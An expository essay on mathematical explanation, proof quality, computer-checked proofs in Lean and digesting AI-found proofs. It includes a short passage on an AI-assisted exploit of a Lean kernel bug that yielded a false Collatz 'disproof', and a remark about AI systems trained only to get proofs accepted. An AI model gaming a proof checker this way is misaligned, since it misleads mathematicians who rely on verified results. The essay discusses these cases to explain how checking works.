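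Otto Stolz found a very short proof in 1885. If the limit is positive, then from some point m onwards the drop from Bₙaₙ to Bₙ₊₁aₙ₊₁ is at least ρaₙ₊₁, for some fixed ρ > 0. These drops total at most Bₘaₘ, so the terms after aₘ add up to at most Bₘaₘ/ρ.

Alfred Pringsheim complained in 1916 that this proof confirms the test without explaining why the B's can be arbitrary. His own longer proof considers whether the series 1/B₁ + 1/B₂ + … converges. If it does, Kummer's test is just one of the older tests. If it diverges, some algebra turns the condition into that same older test with different numbers. So every choice of B's amounts to a test that was already familiar.

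Pringsheim's proof can't be explanatory under Steiner's theory, because a characterising property has to single something out, and nothing singles out an arbitrary sequence. "Converges or diverges" is true of every series, just as "even or odd" is true of every whole number. But the counterexample depends on trusting Pringsheim's judgement that his proof is explanatory. Hafner and Mancosu also quote Konrad Knopp, another authority on infinite series, who thought Stolz's short proof first made the test "fully intelligible". So two experts seem to have disagreed about which proof was enlightening.

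Hafner and Mancosu's later counterexample to Kitcher, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, comes from real algebraic geometry. Real closed fields are number systems that obey the same basic algebraic laws as the real numbers. One consists of the real numbers that solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, so it contains √2 but not π. A theorem shows that if a statement in a certain simple language is true in one real closed field, it is true in all of them. A mathematician can therefore use limits to prove such a statement for the real numbers, then transfer it to all the others. This single pattern of argument yields a huge number of conclusions, so it should rank highly under Kitcher's theory.

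But the limits may not exist in the other systems. The sequence 3, 3.1, 3.14, … has no limit in the one without π. In a 1979 book, the geometer Gregory Brumfiel refused to use transfer proofs because, except for the real numbers, they "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it".

Jamie Tappenden raises a similar problem about projective geometry, where exchanging "point" and "line" in a theorem produces another theorem. For example, any two points lie on exactly one line, so any two lines meet in exactly one point. Mathematicians readily use this method to get half their theorems, but they don't usually regard the exchange as explaining them.

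Lange's theory handles these cases better because it allows different kinds of proof to explain different theorems. A drawback is that people may notice different features of a theorem. Lange accepts this and says that extraterrestrials who found other features striking ought to regard other proofs as explanatory. Michael Resnik and David Kushner go further, and suspect that an "explanatory" proof is whatever kind of proof an audience wants. Lange replies that we might want to see all sixteen calculator numbers checked, but that checking them wouldn't explain why 37 divides them.

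Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos define an explanation as something that produces understanding in a reader, and try to use what is known about memory and attention to work out which proofs are likely to do this. A proof is more likely to succeed if it draws attention to its main idea, connects that idea to what the reader already knows, and doesn't require the reader to hold too much in mind at once. Characterising properties, unification and striking features would then be common signs of an explanatory proof, and it wouldn't matter that each has exceptions. This seems the most promising approach, though it is still open to the disputes about what understanding is.

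### Do mathematicians agree?

These arguments rely heavily on what individual mathematicians have said about particular proofs. They would be much weaker if such judgements were a matter of personal taste.

Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of one proposition, including a one-line proof, a visual proof, a proof by contradiction and one that used Taylor series. They found extremely high agreement about which proofs explained the proposition better. This supports philosophers who appeal to shared judgements, although the study covered only one proposition, and proofs that differ this much may be easier to rank than two good ones.

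Judgements of other qualities vary much more. Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked mathematicians how well adjectives described proofs, using a method that psychologists had used to identify five dimensions of personality. Hanna and Larvor report that the adjectives fell into four groups: aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, the 2015 paper on the study, reports that mathematicians who called a proof beautiful were hardly more likely than others to call it simple.

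Inglis and Aberdein then asked 112 mathematicians to rate a single proof on twenty adjectives. The theorem, by James Sylvester and Tibor Gallai, is that if finitely many points in a plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof picks a line L through at least two of the points and one of the points, P, that is not on L, so that the distance between P and L is as small as possible. If L contained three of the points, then two of them, B and C, would lie on the same side of the spot on L closest to P, with B nearer to that spot or exactly on it. B would then be closer to the line through P and C than P is to L, which contradicts the choice of P and L. So L contains exactly two of the points.

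The proof comes from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection that Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler chose for elegance. The mathematicians' responses fell into three groups. One group rated the proof high for beauty, precision and usefulness and low for intricacy. Another rated it useful but low on everything else. The third rated it low on all four dimensions, especially beauty. Most of the mathematicians rated its beauty below the midpoint of the scale. Neither field nor career stage predicted their responses.

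Inglis and Aberdein repeated the experiment and told half the participants where the proof came from. Knowing the source made no difference to applied mathematicians' ratings, but pure mathematicians who knew it rated the proof more beautiful than those who didn't. Apparently some of the agreement about which proofs are beautiful comes from knowing which ones people are supposed to admire.

The two experiments asked different kinds of question, so they do not show that mathematicians agree more about explanation than about beauty. Two people can agree that one proof is better than another while disagreeing about whether either is good. A fair comparison would have the same mathematicians rank the same proofs for both qualities.

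People without mathematical training also have some shared sense of beauty in mathematics. In *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty* (2019), Samuel Johnson and Stefan Steinerberger asked laypeople how similar four simple arguments, including the doubled sum, were to four landscape paintings and, in another study, to four pieces of piano music. The participants agreed with one another more than chance would predict. Other participants rated the arguments and paintings for qualities such as elegance, depth and clarity, and those ratings helped predict which arguments and paintings people found similar. But agreement above chance can still be weak, and four arguments are a small sample.

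Lange suggests that any explanatory proof is beautiful, or at least not ugly, because the same feature makes it both explanatory and beautiful. A theorem can be beautiful without such a proof. Frank Morley discovered around 1900 that if you divide each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, the neighbouring dividing lines meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Lange says nobody has found a proof of this that is either beautiful or explanatory. Admirers of John Conway's proof, which starts from the equilateral triangle and builds the original one around it, would probably disagree.

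Mathematicians disagree about what a proof may contain. If we already know that the graph of x − sin x always rises, we can see from a rough sketch that it can't cross zero twice. Hanna and Larvor report that Keith Weber and Mejía-Ramos asked mathematics professors about inferences like this in teaching, and slightly more than half accepted them. Very few accepted inferences that needed an accurate drawing, such as concluding from the graph that the function always rises.

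Hanna and Larvor use this evidence to criticise how educators and philosophers quote famous mathematicians. Their main example is Thurston's essay, which has more than 900 citations across its editions. Fifteen other well-known mathematicians also replied to Jaffe and Quinn, but hardly anyone quotes them. Hanna and Larvor point out that Thurston's strongest argument applies mainly to new work that nobody else can check yet. Those who quote him as speaking for the profession also tend to leave out his warning against assuming that mathematicians share one settled practice of proof.

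### What makes a result matter

The fact about calculator numbers has a good explanation but almost no importance. G. H. Hardy gave a similar example in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). Apart from numbers that read the same both ways, only two four-digit numbers are multiples of their own reversals: 8712 = 4 · 2178 and 9801 = 9 · 1089. Hardy thought this fact suited a newspaper puzzle column but would not appeal much to a mathematician.

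Hardy gave two theorems from ancient Greece as examples of serious mathematics, that there are infinitely many primes and that √2 is not a fraction. He considered them serious because their ideas connect with many others. For Hardy, seriousness required generality and depth. He pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with irrational numbers lying deeper than whole numbers. Deep ideas are usually harder to grasp, but he did not think depth and difficulty were the same. He thought a beautiful proof should be surprising, seem inevitable once seen, and use simple means for what it achieves. Hardy gave little weight to practical use and was proud that his own work had none. Number theory, which he worked on, later became the basis of widely used codes, so usefulness is hard to judge in advance.

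Hardy's idea of generality suits some parts of mathematics better than others. Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), distinguished mathematicians who solve problems to understand mathematics better from those who want to understand mathematics to solve problems. He thought the second group, which includes many people in combinatorics, got too little respect because their results looked like unrelated puzzles. Their general ideas are often methods and rules of thumb that nobody states as theorems.

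One of his examples is an argument that Paul Erdős published in 1947. A special case shows that in a group of 100 people, where any two are either friends or strangers, there need not be ten who are all friends with one another or all strangers. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends or strangers. Ten people form 45 pairs, so the chance that a particular ten are all friends or all strangers is 2/2⁴⁵, which is 1/2⁴⁴. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten people from 100, and 2⁴⁴ is about 17.6 trillion, so on average fewer than one group of ten will be all friends or all strangers. At least one arrangement of friends and strangers must therefore contain no such group.

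Hardly anyone needs to know this about 100 people. But combinatorialists now routinely use the same method, proving that something exists by showing that a random choice has a chance of producing it. By Hardy's standard the statement might not be very serious, but the method is as fruitful as many famous theorems.

In *What Is Good Mathematics?* (2007), Tao listed more than twenty things people mean by good mathematics, including solving a major problem, inventing a technique, explaining a subject well, and being useful, elegant or deep. He didn't try to rank them. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?*, he recalls that he wrote the essay partly because he kept hearing people dismiss work for a single reason, such as a proof being too complicated or too simple to be valuable.

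Tao thinks that people with different values eventually converge on the same work. The main example in his essay is Endre Szemerédi's 1975 theorem that any collection containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, contains evenly spaced runs of every length. The theorem turned out to be connected to other areas of mathematics. Furstenberg proved it again with ideas from the study of physical systems over time, and Gowers did so with an extension of Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves. Ben Green and Tao then used it to show that the primes, which make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers, also contain such runs of every length. One example is 5, 11, 17, 23, 29.

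Tao also judges a piece of mathematics by whether it connects with other good mathematics. His interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, remarked that this sounds circular. It does, but people can often recognise a connection without first deciding what counts as good. For example, René Descartes connected equations with curves, so people could use each to solve problems about the other. Tao adds that convergence happens only in healthy subjects and may take time. He imagines a field where mathematicians value short proofs so much that they produce opaque two-line proofs of deep theorems and lose their intuition.

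### An unexpected proof about primes

The elementary proof of the prime number theorem is a good test of these criteria, because the theorem had already been proved fifty years earlier. It states that the number of primes up to x is about x divided by the natural logarithm of x. For a million, this gives 72,382, while the true number is 78,498. The ratio of the two approaches 1 as x grows. The original proofs, by Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin, used complex numbers, which don't appear in the statement. In 1921 Hardy said that a proof without them seemed extremely unlikely, and that if someone found one, mathematicians would have to throw out their books and rewrite the theory.

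Atle Selberg found the key formula in 1948. It gives each prime p up to x the weight (log p)², and each ordered pair of primes p and q whose product is at most x the weight log p · log q. Selberg showed by elementary means, that is, without complex analysis, that these weights add up to about 2x log x, with an error no larger than a fixed multiple of x. The prime number theorem amounts to the claim that the single primes contribute about half of this total. Erdős used the formula to show that the gaps between consecutive primes become tiny compared with the primes themselves, and Selberg used that result to finish a proof, which is elementary in this sense but not easy to follow.

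Most textbooks still prove the prime number theorem with the zeta function, which gives a more accurate estimate of the number of primes and shows what the error depends on. Most number theorists would probably say that this approach also explains more. People valued the elementary proof because it was difficult and surprising, and because it corrected a belief, which even Hardy had held, about what the theorem required. Some mathematicians also value purity, which means proving a theorem with only the kinds of ideas that occur in its statement.

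### When difficulty changes

It can take decades to see whether a result is fruitful, but people can see at once that everyone who tried a problem has failed to solve it. In *Some Thoughts on Automation and Mathematical Research* (2024), Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist who won the Fields Medal in 2018, examines how much mathematicians rely on difficulty to judge importance. He imagines a program that learns to do mathematical research and asks what would happen to the subject. Mathematicians agree on what is important partly by noticing what seems hard. If machines make some questions easy, people will care less about them and more about those that remain hard. Automation would therefore change which questions mathematicians want to answer, as well as how quickly they answer them.

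Something similar has happened before with calculation. Euler made a notable discovery when he factored 4,294,967,297 as 641 · 6,700,417, refuting Fermat's guess that it was prime. A phone can now find these factors instantly, and nobody would publish a similar result about a number of that size. But mathematicians still value the theorem that a prime is a sum of two squares in at most one way, because it connects primes with the Gaussian integers.

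That evidence suggests that deep and well-connected results may keep their value whatever machines can do, but they may become harder to recognise, because difficulty also serves as evidence of depth. If able people have failed to solve a problem for fifty years, the solution probably needs a new idea, and whoever finds it usually learns the idea and can teach it. A machine may solve the problem without a new idea, or with one that nobody has yet recognised. Mathematicians would then have to look for depth and connections directly, which takes longer and is harder still if nobody can follow the proof.

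## Checking a proof by computer

A theorem can be certain even if nobody has followed its whole proof, because a computer may have done the part that people can't. In a computer-assisted proof, people write the argument and a program does a calculation too long to do by hand. In a computer-checked proof, a proof assistant has accepted a formal proof. The first proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture were computer-assisted, which troubled people, and both theorems later got computer-checked proofs.

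### The four-colour theorem

Kempe's flawed proof of 1879 had a good plan. He supposed that some map needs five colours, and took such a map with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. If one country has three neighbours, merging it into one of them gives a smaller map, which can be coloured with four colours. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free and the map did not need five. Mathematicians call a pattern of countries reducible if an argument like this shows that it cannot appear in a smallest map needing five colours.

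Euler's formula shows that some country has five or fewer neighbours. It is enough to consider maps where three countries meet at every corner, counting the sea as a country. If such a map has V corners, E borders and F countries, then 3V = 2E, because every border has two ends and three borders meet at every corner. Together with Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, this gives 2E = 6F − 12. Each border separates two countries, so a country has on average 2E/F = 6 − 12/F neighbours. This is less than 6, so at least one country has five or fewer.

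Countries with up to five neighbours are therefore an unavoidable set of patterns, meaning that every map contains at least one of them. If all the patterns in an unavoidable set are reducible, no smallest five-colour map can exist. Kempe's argument worked for up to four neighbours but failed for five. In 1976 Appel and Haken replaced the country with five neighbours with nearly 2,000 larger patterns. Their computer took over a thousand hours to check that the patterns were reducible, according to Asterisk's *Automating Math*. They showed by hand, in some 400 pages of diagrams, that the set was unavoidable. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found a significant error in the part done by hand, which Appel and Haken repaired.

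### Must people be able to survey a proof?

In 1979 Tymoczko argued that a proof is convincing, can be formalised, and can be surveyed, meaning that a person can follow it from beginning to end. Nobody can survey the calculation for the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe its result, but these include evidence that the machine and its program work properly, which is the kind of evidence physicists have about their instruments. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who calls the four-colour theorem proved has changed what "proof" means. He compared appealing to a computer to a practice among imaginary Martians, whose greatest mathematician, Simon, settles some questions without giving reasons, until "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in their proofs.

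The philosopher Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveyability is not part of what a proof is. If a new tool lets people check longer proofs, the concept of proof stays the same. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that mathematics had always relied on this kind of evidence. Someone who multiplies 641 by 6,700,417 on paper, for example, has to trust that they copied the digits correctly.

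These replies seem right about what "proof" means. Tymoczko was still right that a person who accepts the four-colour theorem depends on something they cannot go through themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a similar point about proofs checked in Lean. He believes the results, but regards his belief as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proofs himself.

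Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. It includes a proof that the program for checking the patterns is correct. So people no longer have to trust a program written for one theorem, only a general checker that many others use, but they still can't check the whole calculation by hand.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the way greengrocers stack oranges. The stack repeats a cube with a ball centred at each corner and in the middle of each face. An eighth of each corner ball and half of each face ball lie inside the cube, which makes 8/8 + 6/2 = 4 balls. The balls touch along the diagonals of the faces, so if their radius is r, a diagonal is 4r and a side is 2√2·r. The balls therefore fill

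4 · (4/3)πr³ / (16√2·r³) = π/√18

of the cube, or about 74%.

Hales announced a proof in 1998, partly based on work by his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not certify all the calculations and had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005.

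Hales had already started a project to write a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says the proof took about 20 person-years and is about 500,000 lines long. He contrasts this with Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, in which AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

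### How a proof assistant works

Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Here is the theorem about sums of two squares, with the school-algebra proof, in Lean:

```
import Mathlib

def IsSumTwoSq (n : ℤ) : Prop := ∃ a b : ℤ, n = a^2 + b^2

theorem product (x y : ℤ) (hx : IsSumTwoSq x) (hy : IsSumTwoSq y) :
    IsSumTwoSq (x * y) := by
  obtain ⟨a, b, rfl⟩ := hx
  obtain ⟨c, d, rfl⟩ := hy
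  exact ⟨a*c - b*d, a*d + b*c, by ring⟩
```

The line that starts with "def" defines n to be a sum of two squares if there are whole numbers a and b, possibly negative or zero, with n = a² + b². If zero were not allowed, 2 = 1² + 1² would be a sum of two squares but 2 · 2 = 4 would not, and the theorem would be false.

The formal statement begins at "theorem" and ends just before ":= by". It is the claim that if two whole numbers x and y are each a sum of two squares, then so is xy. To know what has been proved, a reader needs only the definition and this statement.

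The remaining lines are the proof. The first two name the numbers whose squares add up to x and y. The last supplies ac − bd and ad + bc, and runs a program called "ring", which shows by ordinary algebra that their squares add up to xy. We don't have to trust "ring", because it must produce a complete formal proof of the identity.

Lean's kernel, the part that accepts or rejects proofs, checks every step of a formal proof against a fixed set of rules. The kernel is small compared with the rest of Lean, so experts can inspect it closely. A person, a program like "ring" or an AI system can write a proof in any way, since the kernel checks only the finished proof.

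The first line imports Mathlib, the shared library, which already contains the whole numbers and the laws of algebra. Hales says it has nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors. Experts review what goes into it, so a statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions is much easier to judge than one that relies on new definitions.

Lean's rules are about as safe as those of ordinary set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory, with an added assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. The paper proves that the two systems also agree on which statements about whole numbers, and sets of whole numbers, are provable. If Lean accepts a false theorem, the cause is therefore much more likely to be a programming mistake than the rules.

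### A formal statement that says something else

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a small example of a wrong statement. He writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. It is worse if the formal statement is true but weaker than the theorem people think it expresses.

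OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Buzzard found that 290 of the results came with Lean code, and that in around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, paper 194 announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything, but a reader could still be misled by seeing that a paper comes with Lean code.

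Checking a statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's proof works. If one of the exceptional groups were defined wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false. This reasoning is weaker for a theorem with many assumptions, because any conclusion can be proved in Lean if the formal versions of those assumptions contradict one another.

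A formal proof can also establish the right theorem without showing that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. A user who saw only that Lean accepted it would think the original argument was correct.

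They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The two proofs add up different series. In the paper, a term at distance r from the centre of a two-dimensional grid is at most about 1/r³. There are roughly r points at each distance, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses the fifth derivative to get terms of about 1/r⁴, which shrink faster than necessary for the sum to be finite.

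This does not affect the main theorem, whose formal proof Lean accepts, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's lemma is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to use the lemma elsewhere can't cite the Lean code for the version with m + 4.

### A fault in the checker

Known bugs in the kernel were rare until July 2026, when people began using AI systems to look for them. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, observes that nobody reported a soundness bug, one that lets the kernel accept a false theorem, during the entire history of Lean 3, the previous version.

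The best-known case involves the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI help. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

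de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, gives the developers' account. Lean, which he created, lets users build new types of object out of existing ones. A type can carry a parameter, a kind of label, that nothing else in its definition mentions. In certain nested types, the kernel dropped such labels before checking them, so a meaningless expression could pass unexamined and lead to a proof of a contradiction. From a contradiction, anything follows. Lean's ordinary input stage would have caught the expression, but the proof used a program that sent it directly to the kernel.

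Nanoda did check the labels, but it had a different bug, involving the name of a type elsewhere in the proof. Its developers had fixed that bug a week earlier, and Kumar's repository had passed the old version. The meaningless expression in the disproof was hidden in a form that the old nanoda also accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

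On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour. They later made the kernel check more of its own assumptions and added tests based on the exploit. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search for more mistakes. The developers fixed everything it found, and nanoda would have caught all of it. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) list twelve changes to the kernel. Two of them fix soundness bugs that could also make Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, accept an invalid proof unless the user ran a separate checker as well.

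In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Lean now comes with four extra kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of its own consistency, which Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's supervision. A translation of con-leche into Rust guards against faults in Lean's own compiler. A single command checks a project with all the kernels, but the extra ones do not yet work on the largest projects, one of which has over 50 million lines.

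DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that the Collatz episode supports the case they made with Perlis in 1979. They ask who checks the checker, and blame "shared architectural blind spots" for nanoda's failure. De Moura's account contradicts that explanation, since the two bugs were unrelated. Their question is still fair, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, and relying on that proof means trusting that kernel.

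Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that separate checkers help much. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Nanoda's success with the bugs Selsam found is some evidence against him, although those bugs were found by searching for them, not because nanoda had reported an error.

Separate checkers protect well against accidents, because two programs written by different people will rarely make the same mistake. They protect less well against someone who looks for a flawed proof that both will accept, or against an AI system trained only to get its proofs accepted. But the bugs behind the Collatz episode are no reason to doubt ordinary proofs, which don't send strange types directly to the kernel.

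### What Scholze learned from a formal proof

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked Lean users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, a project he called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The theorem belongs to their theory of "liquid" vector spaces, which is meant to let mathematicians use the tools of algebra in analysis. It states that certain groups, which measure the obstacles to building larger spaces out of smaller ones, are all zero. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem. He had spent much of 2019 on the proof, suspected that nobody else had gone through the details, and still had some doubts.

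A group led by Johan Commelin finished the hardest part by the end of May 2021 and the whole theorem in July 2022, about 19 months after the challenge. The proof was correct apart from small slips. One of these worried Scholze for a while, but fixing it needed only minor changes. The proof measures the size of an element in a quotient by the smallest size among its representatives, but there may be no smallest one, only sizes that approach a limit. Scholze thought an ordinary reader would probably have missed this.

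Scholze also learned why his proof worked. He had not understood why it had to move from the real numbers to a more complicated system built from whole numbers. The spaces in the theorem use a notion of size for which the set of small elements need not be convex, and many standard methods fail for sets that are not convex. For example, the points with √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1 form a four-pointed star that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them.

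The formalisers needed a result called Gordan's lemma, which concerns whole-number points in convex regions. For example, every whole-number point in the region 0 ≤ y ≤ 2x is a sum of copies of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), so (3, 5) is (1, 1) + (1, 2) + (1, 2). When Scholze saw how much convex geometry the formal proof required, he realised that the argument turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

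He learned this while people worked through his argument and asked him questions. When AI writes 13 million lines in 11 days, there may be no such conversation, but a proof's author can still learn from the result. Zeilberger (2026) reports that a formalisation released by Google DeepMind revealed a faulty step in one of his papers and an easy way to fix it. He suspects that the referees read the passage too quickly because they believed the lemma, which was true.

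### What to do with a computer-checked proof

Buzzard proposes four questions about any Lean proof: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether a second kernel accepts it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports what happened when the owners of a website asked these questions about their own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen of the site's descriptions claimed more than the files proved, which is a good reason to begin with the statement.

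1. Find the main theorem in the code and compare its formal statement with the one in the paper, including every assumption. Do this before looking at the proof.
2. Read any definitions that don't come from Mathlib. Try them on simple cases, such as 0 and the smallest examples, and make sure that at least one object satisfies all the assumptions together.
3. Compile the code, or ask someone with a large enough computer to do it. Use a sandbox, which stops a program from touching other files, because AI-generated code could do anything. Buzzard needed a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.
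4. List the axioms that the proof uses. Mathematicians normally allow three. One treats equivalent statements as equal, another lets users treat related objects as the same, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice. A placeholder for a missing proof also appears in the list.
5. If you have any reason to distrust the source, run Comparator, which checks the proof against a separate file containing only the statement. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, carries instructions. Then use at least one other kernel, and make sure that both are up to date.
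6. Before using a lemma or a method from the written paper, look for that exact result in the code. If it isn't there, check the argument as you would check any other.

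## Making a machine-found proof understandable

Someone who has gone through all these checks knows that a theorem is true and can cite it, but may not understand why it is true. Tao calls the remaining work digestion, which turns a correct but obscure proof into something that people understand and can use.

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao divided problem solving into stages, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*. First someone generates a proof and someone verifies it, and AI systems are already good at both. Then people have to explain the proof well enough for others to follow it, and the community has to decide that the result is worth using. A few results reach the textbooks, a stage Tao calls canonicalisation. In the written version of the talk, quoted in McBurnett's *After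 the heroes* (2026), he describes this stage as giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao wants mathematicians to honour the work of digesting proofs more and to care less about who proves a theorem first.

Finding, checking and explaining a proof used to be hard to separate. A mathematician who found a proof usually understood it, and had to explain it to get it past a referee. Now an AI system can find a proof and a proof assistant can check it before anyone has explained it.

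### Steps in digesting a proof

Mathematicians digested several machine-found results in 2026. They had no written procedure, but between them they did most of the following, in varying order.

1. Make sure that the theorem is the one people care about, since there is little point in explaining a proof of something else.
2. Find the one or two ideas that do the work. Much of a long proof is routine once these are clear.
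3. Ask what each choice in the proof is for. Try a different choice and see what goes wrong.
4. Shorten the proof. A slightly weaker theorem may have a much simpler one.
5. Split what is left into lemmas that people can check and reuse separately.
6. Look for known theory behind the ideas. A specialist may recognise an old method in an unfamiliar form.
7. Work out a small case with actual numbers.
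8. Try to generalise the argument, and find out where it stops working.
9. Write it up for a particular kind of reader, and admit which steps still look like luck.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that send each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The variables are complex numbers, and there can be any number of them. At each point, the rates of change of the three outputs with respect to the three inputs form a 3 × 3 table, whose determinant is the Jacobian. If the Jacobian is not 0 at a point, the map sends different points near it to different places, so the map has a local inverse. The conjecture is that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map has an inverse that is also given by polynomials. For example, the two-variable map (x, y + x²) has Jacobian 1, and its inverse is (x,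 y − x²). With one variable the conjecture is easy, because a polynomial with a constant derivative is a straight line.

The problem dates from the nineteenth century. On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables, in a short post on X. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem and the AI model Claude Fable for working on it during the World Cup final. The new point has the coordinates

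(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

To refute the conjecture, one has to show that the Jacobian is constant and that two different points go to the same place. The second part is arithmetic. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the three coordinates are

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

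Changing the signs of x and y leaves the first output alone and changes the signs of the other two. So (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0).

The Jacobian takes more work. It is easy to find when x = 0:

| | Rate in x | Rate in y | Rate in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| Second output | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| Third output | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros make the determinant −2 for all y and z. Expanding it by hand for every x is tedious. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof assistant, on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

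The reader now knows that the conjecture is false, but the map still looks like a miracle. The Jacobian of a map built from three polynomials of degree seven can have degree 18, so more than 1,300 of its coefficients must be zero, while the polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that a brute-force search was unlikely to find the map.

### What the digestion added

The next day, on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao removed most of the miracle. Other people had already explained the map in geometric terms, and he wanted a version that used little algebraic geometry. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one:

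(aX + bY)(cX² + dXY + eY²) = acX³ + (ad + bc)X²Y + (ae + bd)XY² + beY³.

The product of the linear factor L and the quadratic factor Q does not determine L, because a typical cubic has three linear factors and any of them could be L. But if the cubic changes slightly, its factors change only slightly, so someone who knew which one was L can still identify it. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, which is what a counterexample needs.

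Two conditions turn this into a map with three inputs and three outputs. Multiplying L by a number λ and dividing Q by λ leaves the product unchanged, so Tao fixes the scale by requiring

a²e − abd + b²c = 1.

The left side is called the resultant, and it is 0 exactly when L is a factor of Q. The rescaling multiplies the resultant by λ, so when it is not 0, only one λ makes it 1. Tao also requires the coefficient of X²Y in the product, ad + bc, to be 1. The outputs are the product's other three coefficients.

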